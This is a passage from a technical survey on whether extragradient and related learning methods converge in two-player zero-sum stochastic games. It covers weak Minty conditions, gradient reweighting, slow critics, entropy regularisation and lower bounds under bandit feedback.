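and r is the distance from the solution at the origin. The players rotate around the origin and drift outwards wherever g is negative, which is between r = ¾ and r = 1. In continuous time, play that starts in this ring ends up on the circle r = 1 and stays there. The most negative value of g is about −0.016, so the weak Minty condition holds with ρ ≈ 0.032.

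In an EG step of size η, the drift raises the squared distance to the origin by a fraction of at most about 0.032η, and the look-ahead lowers it by a fraction of about η², as it does on xy. With η = 0.1, the look-ahead is stronger, and EG spirals into the origin. With η = 0.01, the drift is stronger in most of the ring, and EG settles near the circle r = 1. So a step can be too short as well as too long under the weak Minty condition.

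### The EG+ step

Diakonikolas and colleagues use a modified method, EG+, whose trial step γ is longer than its real step η:

z̃ = z − γF(z), z⁺ = z − ηF(z̃).

Hsieh and colleagues used the same idea against noise. Expanding the squared distance as for EG gives

‖z⁺ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − 2η⟨F(z̃), z̃ − z*⟩ − η(γ − η)‖F(z̃)‖² − ηγ(1 − γ²L²)‖F(z)‖².

If γ = η, the third term on the right vanishes and this is the descent inequality for EG. If γ > η, that term can absorb the failure of the Minty condition, which adds at most ηρ‖F(z̃)‖². For γ ≤ 1/L the last term is never positive, so one can drop it:

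‖z⁺ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − η(γ − η − ρ)‖F(z̃)‖².

The distance to z* therefore never increases if γ ≥ η + ρ. If γ > η + ρ, summing over T steps shows that the smallest ‖F(z̃)‖² so far is at most of order 1/T, the same best-iterate rate as under the full Minty condition. Diakonikolas and colleagues take γ = 1/L and η = 1/(2L) and prove this rate for ρ < 1/(4L), although the inequality above allows any ρ < 1/(2L) with these step sizes. They also prove that every limit point of the trial points is a solution.

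Ordinary EG tolerates a smaller violation. Its two step sizes are equal, so only the last term of the expansion can offset the violation. Since ‖F(z̃)‖ ≤ (1 + ηL)‖F(z)‖, that term is large enough if ρ < η(1 − ηL)/(1 + ηL), a bound that is at most about 0.17/L.

### The limit at 1/L

With γ = 1/L, EG+ converges for any ρ < 1/L if η is small enough, but a smaller η slows progress. Pethick and colleagues prove that this trade-off is tight. EG+ fails to converge on some F with ρ = (1 − α)/L when the real step is a fixed fraction α of a trial step of length 1/L.

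A game that Böhm tested lies exactly at the limit:

f(x, y) = √3·xy − ½x² + ½y².

Here L = 2 and ρ = ½ = 1/L. EG+ can converge on this game only if its trial step is longer than 1/L. Pethick and colleagues therefore also propose a version that chooses the trial step from the local slope of F. This version requires ρ to stay below the trial steps, which can be much longer than 1/L where F changes slowly.

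The same game shows that a weak Minty solution need not be an equilibrium. When y = 0, the first player minimises −½x², so x = 0 is its worst choice. The weak Minty condition alone guarantees only a point where F is zero. In stochastic games, however, gradient dominance makes every such point an equilibrium.

Böhm adapted OG in a similar way. His update, OG+, is

z_{k+1} = z_k − a(1 + θ)F(z_k) + aF(z_{k−1}),

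with θ between 0 and 1, and θ = 1 gives OG. If a > ρ and aL ≤ (1 − θ)/(1 + θ), the smallest ‖F(z_k)‖² falls like 1/T. A small θ allows any ρ < 1/L, the same limit as for EG+, with one gradient per step instead of two. Setting θ = 1 leaves no permitted step size, so the theorem says nothing about ordinary OG.

On the game above, OG+ converged in Böhm's test, although ρ = 1/L is just outside the range his theorem covers. With a = 0.4 and θ = 0.1, for example, the distance to the origin shrinks by about 3% per step. But on most problems he found little advantage over EG+, because OG+'s shorter steps cancel the saving in gradient evaluations. He leaves open whether the last iterate has a convergence rate under the weak Minty condition.

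### Weak Minty in the ratio game

Diakonikolas and colleagues found that the weak Minty condition can hold in a ratio game that violates the Minty condition. Their example is the corner game, whose equilibrium is p = q = 0, with s = ½ and ε = 0.49. A stronger condition, which requires a similar inequality between every pair of points, fails in this game.

This instance violates the Minty condition only very slightly. With s = ½, the condition fails only for ε below 0.5, and here ε = 0.49. The product ⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ is negative on about 0.01% of the square of strategy pairs. Its minimum is −0.04, at p = q = 1, where ‖F‖² is about 18. In the coordinates p and q, this gives ρ ≈ 0.0044, and L ≈ 8.8, so ρ is well below 1/(4L).

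Even so, their theorem doesn't apply to this game, because it assumes no constraints. At the equilibrium, F is (0.49, 0.49), not zero. Both players would keep lowering their probabilities if the boundary did not stop them, and EG+ without projections would leave the square.

Pethick and colleagues extended the method to constraints:

z̃ = P(z − γF(z)), z⁺ = z + α(z̃ − z + γF(z) − γF(z̃)).

Without constraints this is EG+ with η = αγ. The point z can lie outside the strategy set, in which case it can't be played. Evaluating F at the projection of z solves this without raising L. In the constrained form of the weak Minty condition, the inequality must also hold after any vector from the normal cone at z is added to F(z). If ρ < 1/L, then with suitable γ and α, every limit point of the trial points is a solution. If in addition every solution satisfies the condition and γ stays below 1/L, the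 iterates converge to a solution. The instance of Diakonikolas and colleagues has only one equilibrium, so both players' current strategies converge to it.

This adds little for that game, since even GDA converges there. The random two-action game, where the players circle and all four of Böhm's methods converged, is a better test. He estimates ρ there at more than ten times L, far outside the range of any of these theorems.

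That estimate appears to be much too high. Calculated directly from the game's formulas, the ratio −2⟨F(z), z − z*⟩/‖F(z)‖² is largest at p = q = 1, where the inner product is −0.025, ‖F‖² is 1.59, and the ratio is about 0.032. Near the equilibrium the ratio tends to zero, because the inner product is cubic in the deviations and ‖F‖² is quadratic. So ρ ≈ 0.032, which is about a quarter of 1/L, since L ≈ 8. The theorem of Pethick and colleagues therefore covers this game, and their method converges to its equilibrium from any starting point.

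The weak Minty argument doesn't explain why ordinary EG converged there in the test by Daskalakis and colleagues. The argument requires a trial step longer than ρ, but their step size of 0.01 on the simplex corresponds to 0.005 in the coordinates p and q, well below ρ. The conserved quantity E is the likelier reason EG didn't cycle.

The corner game with the original settings, s = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, is clearly out of range, since ρ ≈ 0.17 and L ≈ 53, which makes ρ about nine times 1/L. EG still reached the equilibrium within 1,000 steps.

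### Weighting the players' gradients

Anagnostides and colleagues remove the failure in the corner game altogether. For any s and ε, the two parts of the Minty product are

first player: p(ε − q − (1 − s)εq)/(1 − (1 − s)p)²,

second player: q(p + ε)/(1 − (1 − s)p).

Multiply the first player's part by the stopping probability, 1 − (1 − s)p, and the terms in pq without a factor ε cancel. The sum becomes

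ε(p + q − (1 − s)pq)/(1 − (1 − s)p),

which is never negative, since pq is at most p. With s = ½, ε = 0.1 and p = q = 1, the two parts were −3.8 and 2.2. The weight of ½ turns the first into −1.9, and the sum is 0.3.

The same correction works in any ratio game if the players know the right weights. The formula for the Minty product contains the factors a = (x*·Sy)/(x·Sy) and b = (x·Sy*)/(x·Sy). Dividing the first player's gradient by a and the second player's by b reduces the product to V(x, y*) − V(x*, y), which is never negative when (x*, y*) is an equilibrium. But a and b depend on the equilibrium strategies, which the players are trying to find.

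If only the first player affects when the game stops, x·Sy = x·s for some vector s. Then b = 1 and

1/a = (x·s) × 1/(x*·s).

The first player can compute x·s from its own strategy and the stopping probabilities of its own actions. The other factor is unknown but constant, so the update can omit it. Its only effect is in the proof, where it changes the weight on the first player's distance from equilibrium relative to the second player's.

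The generalised Minty condition requires a point z* such that the Minty inequality holds after multiplying each part of F(z) by a weight A(z) and a weight W(z*). Both weights must stay between positive bounds, and A must change gradually with z. The players need to know A but not W.

With several states, each player needs a separate weight in each state. The correct weight for state s is

(expected visits to s if this player switches to its equilibrium policy) / (expected visits to s now).

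Shapley's theorem implies that the weighted product is nonnegative in every two-player zero-sum stochastic game. If one player controls all the transitions, the opponent doesn't affect how often each state is visited, so the numerator of the controller's weight is constant and the denominator depends only on the controller's current policy. The other player's weight is 1.

### The single-controller theorem

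Anagnostides and colleagues run OG but divide the controller's gradient at each state by the expected number of visits to that state. In the ratio game, this gives the controller a step size of η(x·s), which varies during play but never falls below ηζ. They prove that, with exact gradients, at least one of the first O(1/δ²) iterates is a δ-approximate equilibrium. The constant is polynomial in 1/ζ, the numbers of states and actions, and the mismatch coefficient. The result requires every state to be a possible starting state, and the constant grows if the game rarely starts in one of them.

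The proof adapts the argument by which regrets cancel in matrix games. It applies the regret bound for OG to each player in each state, multiplies each bound by the constant W and adds them up. Under the generalised condition, the weighted total regret cannot be negative, so the sum of the squared movements stays below a constant, however long play continues. At least one of the first T rounds therefore has a movement of order 1/√T or less. A small movement means that neither player can gain much to first order, and gradient dominance then bounds the duality gap.

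This result has the same form as the theorem for two-timescale GDA, but its bound on the number of iterations grows far more slowly as the target error shrinks. Halving the error multiplies this bound by four and the bound of Daskalakis and colleagues by about 5,800. The comparison is not quite fair, because their theorem covers every two-player zero-sum stochastic game with a finite mismatch coefficient and allows the players to estimate gradients from single episodes.

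The 1/δ² rate is guaranteed for some iterate, but not for the last. The proof also implies a result that the theorem does not state. The squared movements have a finite sum over an infinite run, so they tend to zero, and so does the gap of the current strategies. For two players, the limit-point argument used for EG, with the weighted distance in place of the ordinary one, then shows that the last iterate converges to an equilibrium. Neither argument gives a rate for the last iterate.

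The players also need more information than in plain OG. Both have to know which of them controls the transitions, since only the controller rescales its gradient. The controller also has to estimate how often it visits each state, which it can do from its own episodes. An error of order 1/√T in the weights leaves the rate unchanged. Plain OG did about as well in the tests, but the theorem doesn't cover it, so Open Problem 1 remains unanswered even for games with one controller.

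The result extends to some games with more than two players. It requires a single controller and equilibrium collapse, which means that whenever players coordinate their actions so that none gains by ignoring the coordination, playing the same action frequencies independently is also an equilibrium. Zero-sum games have this property if each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from pairwise interactions and one player controls the transitions in each state.

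### Why the weights do not factor in general

If both players affect the stopping probability, the first player's weight is (x·Sy)/(x*·Sy), whose denominator depends on both the unknown x* and the opponent's current strategy y. In the example adapted from Raghavan, the stopping probabilities are S = (½, 1; 1, ½). Let q be the second player's probability of action 1. If x* were always action 1, the denominator would be 1 − q/2, which falls from 1 to ½ as q rises from 0 to 1. If x* were always action 2, it would be ½ + q/2, which rises from ½ to 1. These functions are not proportional, so a first player who doesn't know x* cannot tell whether to lengthen or shorten its steps as q changes.

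The weights still factor if the stopping probability is a product s(a)t(b), because each player can use its own term. But this is a special case, and the stopping probability in the random two-action game does not have this form.

The two repairs therefore cover different games. The weak Minty theorems require ρL < 1, a condition that does not depend on the units used for the strategies, while the weights require a single controller or a product.

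| Ratio game | ρL | Who affects stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Corner game, s = ½, ε = 0.49 | 0.04 | First player |
| Corner game, s = 0.3, ε = 0.1 | 9 | First player |
| Random two-action game | 0.26 | Both |
| Example adapted from Raghavan | 2.9 | Both |

Neither repair covers the last game, although it has only one state and two actions per player. Ordinary EG converges in this game at least from nearby starting points, by the same local argument as in the random game.

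### Cycles and hardness results

The "Forsaken" game is an example where no such condition holds. When strategies are restricted to between −3/2 and 3/2, its solution satisfies the weak Minty condition only with ρ of at least 0.96, about twelve times 1/L. Pethick and colleagues show that EG+ settles on the outer cycle, which attracts nearby play. The methods that escape use the local slope of F, which is about 1.4 near the solution, so they can take trial steps of around 0.7 there, roughly nine times 1/L.

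Pethick and colleagues also constructed a related zero-sum game,

f(x, y) = xy + ψ(x) − ψ(y), with ψ(z) = z²/3 − z⁴/3 + 2z⁶/21.

The origin is a true equilibrium here, and on the strategy set they use, it satisfies the weak Minty condition with ρ < 1/L. Their constrained method therefore converges to it from every starting point. But continuous-time play has an attracting cycle, which can trap EG with short steps. So proving that some class of stochastic games satisfies the weak Minty condition would not guarantee that EG converges with short steps. Open Problem 1 does not specify the size of the constant step, so a proof for one well-chosen longer step would be enough.

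Like "Forsaken", this game lacks gradient dominance, since with y = 0 the first player has another local minimum near x = 1.27. It therefore isn't a counterexample for stochastic games. In a ratio game with two actions per player, a cycle of this kind cannot occur inside the square, because continuous-time play conserves E and so can't approach a cycle from nearby values of E. A counterexample that relies on an attracting cycle in the interior would need a player with at least three actions, or several states.

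Diakonikolas and colleagues describe a 2021 hardness theorem by Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis for general min-max problems with smooth functions and constraints. Finding a point where neither player has more than a small first-order gain is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game. In the worst case, any method that uses only function values and gradients needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of the inverse accuracy, the smoothness constant and the diameter of the constraint set.

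A convergence proof with a polynomial rate must therefore use more than smoothness. Shapley's algorithm and two-timescale GDA have guarantees in two-player zero-sum stochastic games, so the theorem's hardness result does not carry over to these games. Their functions V are easier than the worst smooth functions. The further hardness results that Anagnostides and colleagues cite for stationary equilibria concern stochastic games that are not zero-sum or have more than two players. Open Problem 1 is only about whether EG converges, however slowly.

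### The status of Open Problem 1

A brief literature search in December 2026 found neither a proof nor a counterexample. *Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Li, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that the question had no well-known answer by October of that year. Li observes that existing policy-gradient methods with global guarantees treat the two players differently, and presents a new method as apparently the first simple and symmetric policy-based one that converges globally. A known proof for EG in general stochastic games would contradict this claim, although a proof for the ratio game alone might not. Li's method solves a regularised matrix game in every state at each iteration, so it is neither EG nor a method for independent learners.

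This evidence is weak, partly because AI systems now help with such proofs and new results appear quickly. For example, *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to help with calculations in its proofs and to check them. A short search could easily miss a recent answer to a question this specific.

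## Changing the algorithm: slow value estimates and entropy regularisation

Open Problem 1 is about players who follow the gradient of V itself. Several algorithms avoid its difficulty by instead treating each state as a matrix game, as Shapley's algorithm does, but the players improve their strategies gradually rather than solving each game outright.

### A matrix game in every state

The first player's policy gradient in state s is the expected number of visits to s times the vector Qy, where y is the second player's mixed strategy in s and

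Q(a, b) = R(s, a, b) + Σ P(s′ | s, a, b)V(s′).

Here V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′ with the current policies, so the entries of Q change whenever either player changes its policy in a state that play may reach later. If V(s′) were instead the equilibrium value of s′, Q would be a fixed matrix. The players could drop the factor for visits and run EG or OG on Q in each state, and the usual proof would apply. In the ratio game, this means playing the matrix game R − vS with the correct v.

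The players don't know the equilibrium values, so they use estimates v(s′) and update them slowly. The part of a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps such estimates is called a critic.

In the example adapted from Raghavan, a slow critic gives the players time to approach one equilibrium before it moves. For a value estimate v, the matrix game has 3 + v/2 and 1 + v/2 on the diagonal, and at its equilibrium both players choose action 1 with probability (1 + v/2)/(4 + v). This probability is 0.25 at v = 0 and 0.303 at the true value, 1.070. The value of the players' current policies can be anything from 0 to 6, so if they used it directly as v, the equilibrium probability would move between 0.25 and 0.4 as their policies circled.

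### Why drifting payoffs matter

Changing payoffs can stop a look-ahead step from working even if the equilibrium stays in the same place. Feng, Fu and colleagues (2023) give an example in *On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games*. Up to scale, the payment alternates between xy and −xy each round, and the equilibrium is always the origin.

EG converges here. It evaluates both of its gradients in the same round's game, and each step multiplies the distance to the origin by √(1 − η² + η⁴) whatever the sign. OG predicts the next gradient from the last one, which came from the game with the opposite sign, so its correction points the wrong way. In the long run, every two rounds multiply OG's distance by the larger root of

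μ² − (1 + 4η²)μ + η² = 0.

At μ = 1 the left-hand side is −3η², so this root exceeds one for every step size. With η = 0.1 the distance to the equilibrium grows by 3% every two rounds, about three times as fast as under GDA. After 1,000 rounds, OG has multiplied the distance by about three million, while EG has reduced it to 0.7% of its initial value.

Feng and colleagues prove that EG converges in every unconstrained periodic game of the form x·A_t y, assuming that the matrix stays the same for both of EG's gradient evaluations. Players who learn their gradients by playing need two rounds per step, so the matrix can change within a step. If its sign flips between the trial round and the real one, each EG step multiplies the squared distance to equilibrium by 1 + 3η² + η⁴, and EG diverges too.

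Drift is less harmful if it tends to zero. Suppose the matrix in round t is A + B_t, where B_t tends to zero. Feng and colleagues show that EG converges with no other conditions on B_t. For OG, they also assume that the sizes of the B_t have a finite sum. *Classic but Everlasting* (Chen and Yu, 2025) extends the analysis to constrained games with any number of players that converge to a monotone game. Both EG and OG keep their 1/√T last-iterate rate if the perturbation shrinks like 1/t², but the guaranteed rate drops to T^(−1/4) if it shrinks like 1/t^1.5.

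These theorems don't cover stochastic games, because they assume that the drift in payoffs doesn't depend on what the players do. In a stochastic game, the payoffs in one state drift because the players are still learning in the others, so a convergence proof also has to show that the payoffs settle.

### OG with a slow critic

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent*, gave such a proof for OG. They use a discount factor γ and payments between 0 and 1. In round t, the matrix for state s is

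Q_t(a, b) = R(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b)v_{t−1}(s′).

Both players take an OG step on this matrix in every state, with the same constant step size η. The critic then moves part of the way towards the current payoff:

v_t(s) = (1 − α_t)v_{t−1}(s) + α_t x_t·Q_t y_t.

The fraction α_t is (H + 1)/(H + t), with H = 2/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, α_t starts at 1 and falls to about 0.5 by round 200 and about 0.02 by round 10,000.

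The proof starts from the descent inequality for OG in a single state. The changing matrix adds two terms to the bound on the squared distance to equilibrium,

8η²‖Q_t − Q_{t−1}‖² + 4η‖Q_t − Q*‖,

where Q* is the matrix with the true equilibrium values and the norm is the largest entry. The first term measures how fast the payoffs move. They move only because the critic moves, and after the first rounds the critic moves only because policies have changed somewhere. So a weighted sum of the players' past squared movements, over all states, bounds this term. OG's inequality already contains squared movements with a minus sign, and for small η these are large enough to absorb it.

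The second term measures the error in the payoffs, which Shapley's contraction controls. The error in round t + 1 is at most γ times a weighted average of past errors plus a weighted regret of the players. OG keeps this regret small, as in a matrix game, if the weights change slowly, which they do because α_t tends to zero.

With exact payoffs, the squared distance from both players' current policies to the set of equilibria, averaged over states, falls like 1/T. Strictly, the bound is for g_t, the second sequence in the two-line form of the update. It holds for the last iterate and does not require a unique equilibrium. OG converges linearly in a fixed matrix game, but it converges more slowly here because the critic updates more and more slowly.

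The bound has very large constants. It is of order S²/(η⁴C⁴(1 − γ)⁴T), where S is the number of states and C measures how strongly the gap grows with the distance from equilibrium. C can be tiny for the same reason as in matrix games. The theorem also requires η ≤ 10⁻⁴√((1 − γ)⁵/S). With ten states and γ = 0.9, this means η ≤ 10⁻⁷, and the bound is of order 10³⁴/(C⁴T). The theorem therefore proves that the method converges but gives no useful estimate of how long that takes.

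### What the players have to observe

To compute Q_t exactly, the players would need the rules of the game. Wei and colleagues also give a version that learns from play. In each iteration, both players hold their policies fixed for L rounds, apart from a small probability of choosing an action at random. The first player estimates the cost of action a in state s by averaging

payment + γv_{t−1}(next state)

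over the rounds in which it chose a in s. This average already reflects the opponent's strategy, so the player doesn't need to see the opponent's actions. Each player can also keep its own critic, which it updates from its own payments. What the two players have to share is a timetable, because both must change their policies at the same moments.

The estimates are accurate only if the players visit every state often enough. Wei and colleagues assume that the expected time to get from any state to any other is below a fixed bound, whatever policies the players use. This excludes games in which the players can avoid a state, such as the five-state game of Daskalakis and colleagues, for which two-timescale GDA does have a guarantee.

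Under this assumption, the number of rounds needed to bring the average duality gap below ξ grows as 1/ξ⁸, so halving the gap takes about 256 times as many rounds. For two-timescale GDA, the factor was about 5,800.

Wei and colleagues claim four properties for their method besides its finite-time rate:

- It is convergent, because the policies approach the set of equilibria when both players use it.
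- It is agnostic, because a player needs no information about the opponent's actions.
- It is symmetric, because both players follow the same rule with the same step size.
- It is rational, because a player converges to a best response if the opponent uses any fixed stationary policy.

Rationality follows from the first two. A player who can't see the opponent's actions can't distinguish an opponent with a fixed policy from one who has only a single action in each state. In the single-action game, the opponent trivially follows the algorithm too, so the convergence theorem applies, and the first player's equilibrium policy there is a best response in the original game. This guarantee doesn't cover an opponent who keeps changing its policy. Wei and colleagues note that achieving no regret against arbitrary opponents in stochastic games is known to be computationally hard.

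The players are therefore strongly independent apart from the shared timetable, and both of their current policies converge. This is most of what a positive answer to Open Problem 1 would provide, but it doesn't answer the problem because the algorithm isn't plain EG. In plain EG, the players follow the gradient of V at their current policies, which weights each state by how often play visits it. This algorithm weights every state equally and computes the payoffs from past values.

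### The regularised equilibrium

Another way to steady the players is to change the game itself. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, start with matrix games and reward both players for randomising. With the first player minimising, the new objective is

f_τ(x, y) = x·Ay − τH(x) + τH(y),

where H(x) = −Σ x(a) ln x(a) is the entropy of x and τ > 0 sets the strength of the reward. The regularised game has exactly one equilibrium, and it satisfies

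x(a) proportional to exp(−(Ay)(a)/τ), y(b) proportional to exp((Aᵀx)(b)/τ).

Economists call this the quantal response equilibrium. It also describes players who observe their payoffs with a certain kind of random noise and respond to what they observe. Every action has positive probability, and better actions are more likely.

The regularised equilibrium generally differs from the Nash equilibrium. For example, take the matrix game from Raghavan's example at v = 0, with 3 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its Nash equilibrium has both players choose action 1 with probability 0.25. Solving the two equations gives:

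| τ | First player's probability of action 1 | Second player's probability of action 1 | Duality gap in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.261 | 0.511 | 0.293 |
| 0.1 | 0.226 | 0.281 | 0.054 |
| 0.01 | 0.247 | 0.253 | 0.0055 |

At τ = 0.1, the entropy reward pulls the second player towards one half, and the first player responds by choosing action 1 less often than at the Nash equilibrium. The gap is roughly proportional to τ when τ is small. In general, it is at most τ times the sum of the logarithms of the two players' action counts, and this bound is 0.139 for this game at τ = 0.1.

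### Why the regularised game is easier

The regularised form of OMWU keeps a second sequence g_t alongside the strategies x_t that the first player uses. One round is

x_{t+1}(a) proportional to g_t(a)^(1−ητ)·exp(−η(Ay_t)(a)),

g_{t+1}(a) proportional to g_t(a)^(1−ητ)·exp(−η(Ay_{t+1})(a)),

and the second player does the same with the signs of the payoffs reversed. With τ = 0 this is ordinary OMWU.

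Because of the exponent 1 − ητ, a loss from k rounds ago has a weight of only about (1 − ητ)^k. In the matrix game with δ, ordinary OMWU lowered the probability of row 2 to about 10⁻³⁰ and then took thousands of rounds to raise it again. With τ = 0.1 and losses that differ by at most 1, a player that starts from uniform strategies never makes one action much more than e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as another.

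The rate comes from the implicit step, which uses the opponent's next strategy in place of a prediction. Let z be the current pair of strategies, z⁺ the next pair, z* the regularised equilibrium and KL(u‖w) the Kullback–Leibler divergence from w to u. Take logarithms in the update, subtract the equations for z*, and take the inner product with z⁺ − z*. The payoff terms of the two players cancel because the game is zero-sum, which leaves

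KL(z*‖z⁺) = (1 − ητ)KL(z*‖z) − (1 − ητ)KL(z⁺‖z) − ητKL(z⁺‖z*).

If ητ ≤ 1, the last two terms can only lower the bound, so each step multiplies the divergence by at most 1 − ητ. OMWU predicts the opponent's next strategy, but for small η the term in KL(z⁺‖z) offsets the prediction error, much as negative movement terms do in the regret bound. Cen and colleagues prove the same factor of 1 − ητ for OMWU, with η up to about 1/4 when payments lie between −1 and 1. They also prove it for a version of EG that allows nearly twice the step size but needs two gradients per step.

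This rate has no hidden constant that depends on the game, unlike the linear rates for unregularised matrix games. As with EGPO, setting the regularisation proportional to ε gives an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium after on the order of 1/ε rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The result does not require the Nash equilibrium to be unique.

For a matrix game alone, this guarantee is weaker than the one for players who use running averages of their strategies. With 1,000 actions per player and a target gap of 0.01, the settings of Cen and colleagues give τ ≈ 0.00018, and their bounds guarantee this gap after about 380,000 rounds. The running-average bound of 39/T guarantees it after 3,900. But unlike entropy regularisation, that method doesn't carry over to stochastic games.

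### Two loops or one

For stochastic games, Cen and colleagues remove the drift by holding the payoffs fixed between updates to the value estimates. An outer loop updates the estimates by running Shapley's algorithm on the regularised game. Before each update, an inner loop runs OMWU in every state for a fixed number of rounds. Each outer step reduces the largest error in the values by a factor of γ, apart from the error left by solving each state's game only approximately.

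Finding a policy pair with a duality gap of ε takes on the order of 1/((1 − γ)³ε) iterations, up to logarithmic factors. This iteration count doesn't depend on the number of states or on a constant like C, though each iteration updates every state. In a test on a random game with 100 states, 20 actions per player and γ = 0.99, the values converged faster when τ was larger, as the theory predicts.

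The policies the players use during the run don't settle, however, because every inner loop restarts from uniform strategies. The guarantee is for the policies at the end of the last inner loop. The players also need to know when each loop ends, and they need exact expected payoffs for their own actions. The new value estimate for a state includes both players' entropies, so a player who sees only the payments also has to learn the opponent's entropy there.

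*Faster Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Cen, Chi, Du and Xiao, 2022) replaces the two loops with a single loop that updates policies and value estimates together. Ma (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, reports that this method needs on the order of H³/ε iterations in two-player games, where H is now the number of rounds in the game.

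### More than two players

Ma extends the single loop to networks of players. Each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from pairwise interactions with its neighbours, and all players' payoffs add up to zero. Some players may be controllers, who are neighbours of everyone else. In each state the game picks a controller at random, with fixed probabilities, and that player's action determines the distribution of the next state. Several players can therefore influence the transitions, unlike in the single-controller games of Anagnostides and colleagues.

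In each round, the players update their policies in every state with regularised OMWU. The estimated payoffs then move a fraction ητ of the way to their new values. This fraction stays constant, whereas in the method of Wei and colleagues it shrinks to zero.

The proof works backwards from the final round. The payoffs there don't depend on future values, so they stay fixed and the policies converge. The payoffs in the round before can then settle, and so on back to the first round. With N players and at most A actions each, the most any player could gain by deviating falls below ε after about N²H³ log(A)/ε iterations, up to logarithmic factors.

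This result depends on the fixed number of rounds. Ma notes from earlier work that if such a game has three or more players and continues indefinitely with discounting, computing even an approximate equilibrium in stationary policies is PPAD-hard in general.

Ma tested the method on ten random games with three players, five rounds, two states and two actions per player. Its final gaps were about the same as those of a method that solves the rounds one by one, and they shrank with τ as predicted. But even in these tiny games, the runs with τ = 0.001 took 20 million iterations.

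The method is also far from independent learning, because every player knows the full rules of the game and sees all the other players' current policies before each update. Plain EG with exact gradients needs neither, because a player's own gradient contains all the information about its opponents that the update requires.

### Symmetric policy iteration

Li's method removes the slow critic. It evaluates the current pair of policies exactly, puts their values into the matrix for each state, and moves both players directly to the regularised equilibrium of that state's matrix game. Without the regularisation, this would be the Pollatschek–Avi-Itzhak algorithm, which can cycle.

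Li explains the difference through Newton's method, which solves an equation by repeatedly replacing a function with its tangent. The equation here requires the value estimates to be unchanged by one step of Shapley's algorithm. Without regularisation, the value of a matrix game has kinks as a function of its entries, and Newton's method can jump back and forth across a kink. The entropy term rounds the kinks off. With entropy regularisation and payments between 0 and 1, one iteration turns an error e in the values into an error of at most

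2γ²e²/(τ(1 − γ)).

If e is small compared with τ, the error shrinks very quickly.

In the one-state game where the old algorithm alternates between 12 and 4, the regularised algorithm with τ = 1 and the same starting estimate of 12 produces estimates of 7.22, 8.01 and 8.00. The true value is 8. The policies are still biased, since both players choose their equilibrium action with probability 0.731 instead of 1. A smaller τ reduces this bias, but if τ shrinks too soon, the kinks return. Li therefore lowers τ by a constant factor per iteration, slowly enough that the error in the values shrinks as fast as τ does.

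The duality gap of the current policies then falls below ε after on the order of log(1/ε)/(1 − γ)² iterations, up to logarithmic factors in the number of actions and 1/(1 − γ). This dependence on ε is much better than the 1/ε of the other regularised methods, but each iteration takes far more computation. With ten actions per player and γ = 0.9, the guaranteed error in the values halves about every 4,100 iterations. Shapley's algorithm, which also solves one matrix game per state in each iteration, halves the error about every seven iterations. The advance is therefore mainly conceptual, because it shows that a symmetric method that works directly with the values of the current policies can converge without cycling.

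EG needs only each player's own gradient and changes the policies in small steps. Symmetric policy iteration requires knowing the whole payoff matrix for each state, over both players' actions, and solving that matrix game for both players at once. Li leaves open whether independent learners could do this.

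## Learning from one's own payoffs alone

Most of the guarantees so far assume that each player sees its exact gradient, which in a matrix game lists the expected payoff of every action. A real independent learner draws one action from its mixed strategy and sees only the resulting payoff, not the opponent's action. In a stochastic game, it may also have to learn from a single continuing run of play, with no restarts to put it in the states it needs to practise.

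### Why the last iterate is slower

A player with bandit feedback can still estimate its whole loss vector. If it chose action a with probability x(a) and lost ℓ, the estimate is ℓ/x(a) for action a and zero for every other action. This estimate is correct on average, but a loss of 1 on an action with probability 0.001 produces an estimate of 1,000.

With EXP3-IX, a version of multiplicative weights that makes these estimates slightly smaller to limit their variance, the gap of the average strategies falls like 1/√t. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) proves that when players learn independently, the gap of their current strategies can fall no faster than t^(−1/4). At that rate, halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with 4 times as many for the average strategies.

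The proof uses games in which the first player pays the second either 1 or nothing. The probability of paying 1 is

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Row 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Suppose ε is either 0.01 or −0.01. In both games, the second player's equilibrium strategy is to choose each column half the time. The first player should choose row 1 with probability 0.515 in one game and 0.485 in the other. No single strategy for the first player brings the gap below 0.005 in both games, so the first player has to find out the sign of ε to do better.

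But if the second player plays its equilibrium strategy, both rows have an expected loss of ½ in both games, and the first player learns nothing about which game it is playing. If the second player instead chooses column 1 with probability ½ + δ, the expected loss of row 1 differs between the games by 0.04δ. The first player then needs on the order of 1/(0.04δ)² plays of row 1 to tell the games apart, which is about 2,500 when δ = ½. If the second player can lose at most 0.01 to a best response, it must keep δ below about 0.03, and the first player needs about 700,000 plays.

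The same trade-off gives the exponent. If the gap in round t is at most of order t^(−a), so is δ. Over T rounds, the information about the sign of ε is then at most of order ε²T^(1−2a). To guarantee a gap of order T^(−a), the first player must detect the sign of an ε of that size. For such an ε the bound on the information is of order T^(1−4a), which therefore can't tend to zero. Hence a is at most ¼.

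Independence is hard to define exactly here, because players could send each other messages through their actions. Fiegel and colleagues instead assume that nobody observes the second player's actions. This doesn't hurt the second player, because its equilibrium strategy is the same in every game of the family. If the first player could see the second player's actions, it could estimate each entry of the matrix separately, and a rate of about 1/√t would be possible.

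The bound of t^(−1/4) applies to the root-mean-square gap over repeated runs. For the mean gap, the limit is t^(−1/3). Fiegel and colleagues show that a simple scheme achieves both rates, up to logarithmic factors. In most rounds the players use the average strategies from EXP3-IX, and in a shrinking fraction they run EXP3-IX itself to learn more. For the root-mean-square gap this fraction is 1/√t, so T rounds include about 2√T learning rounds, enough for an error of order T^(−1/4).

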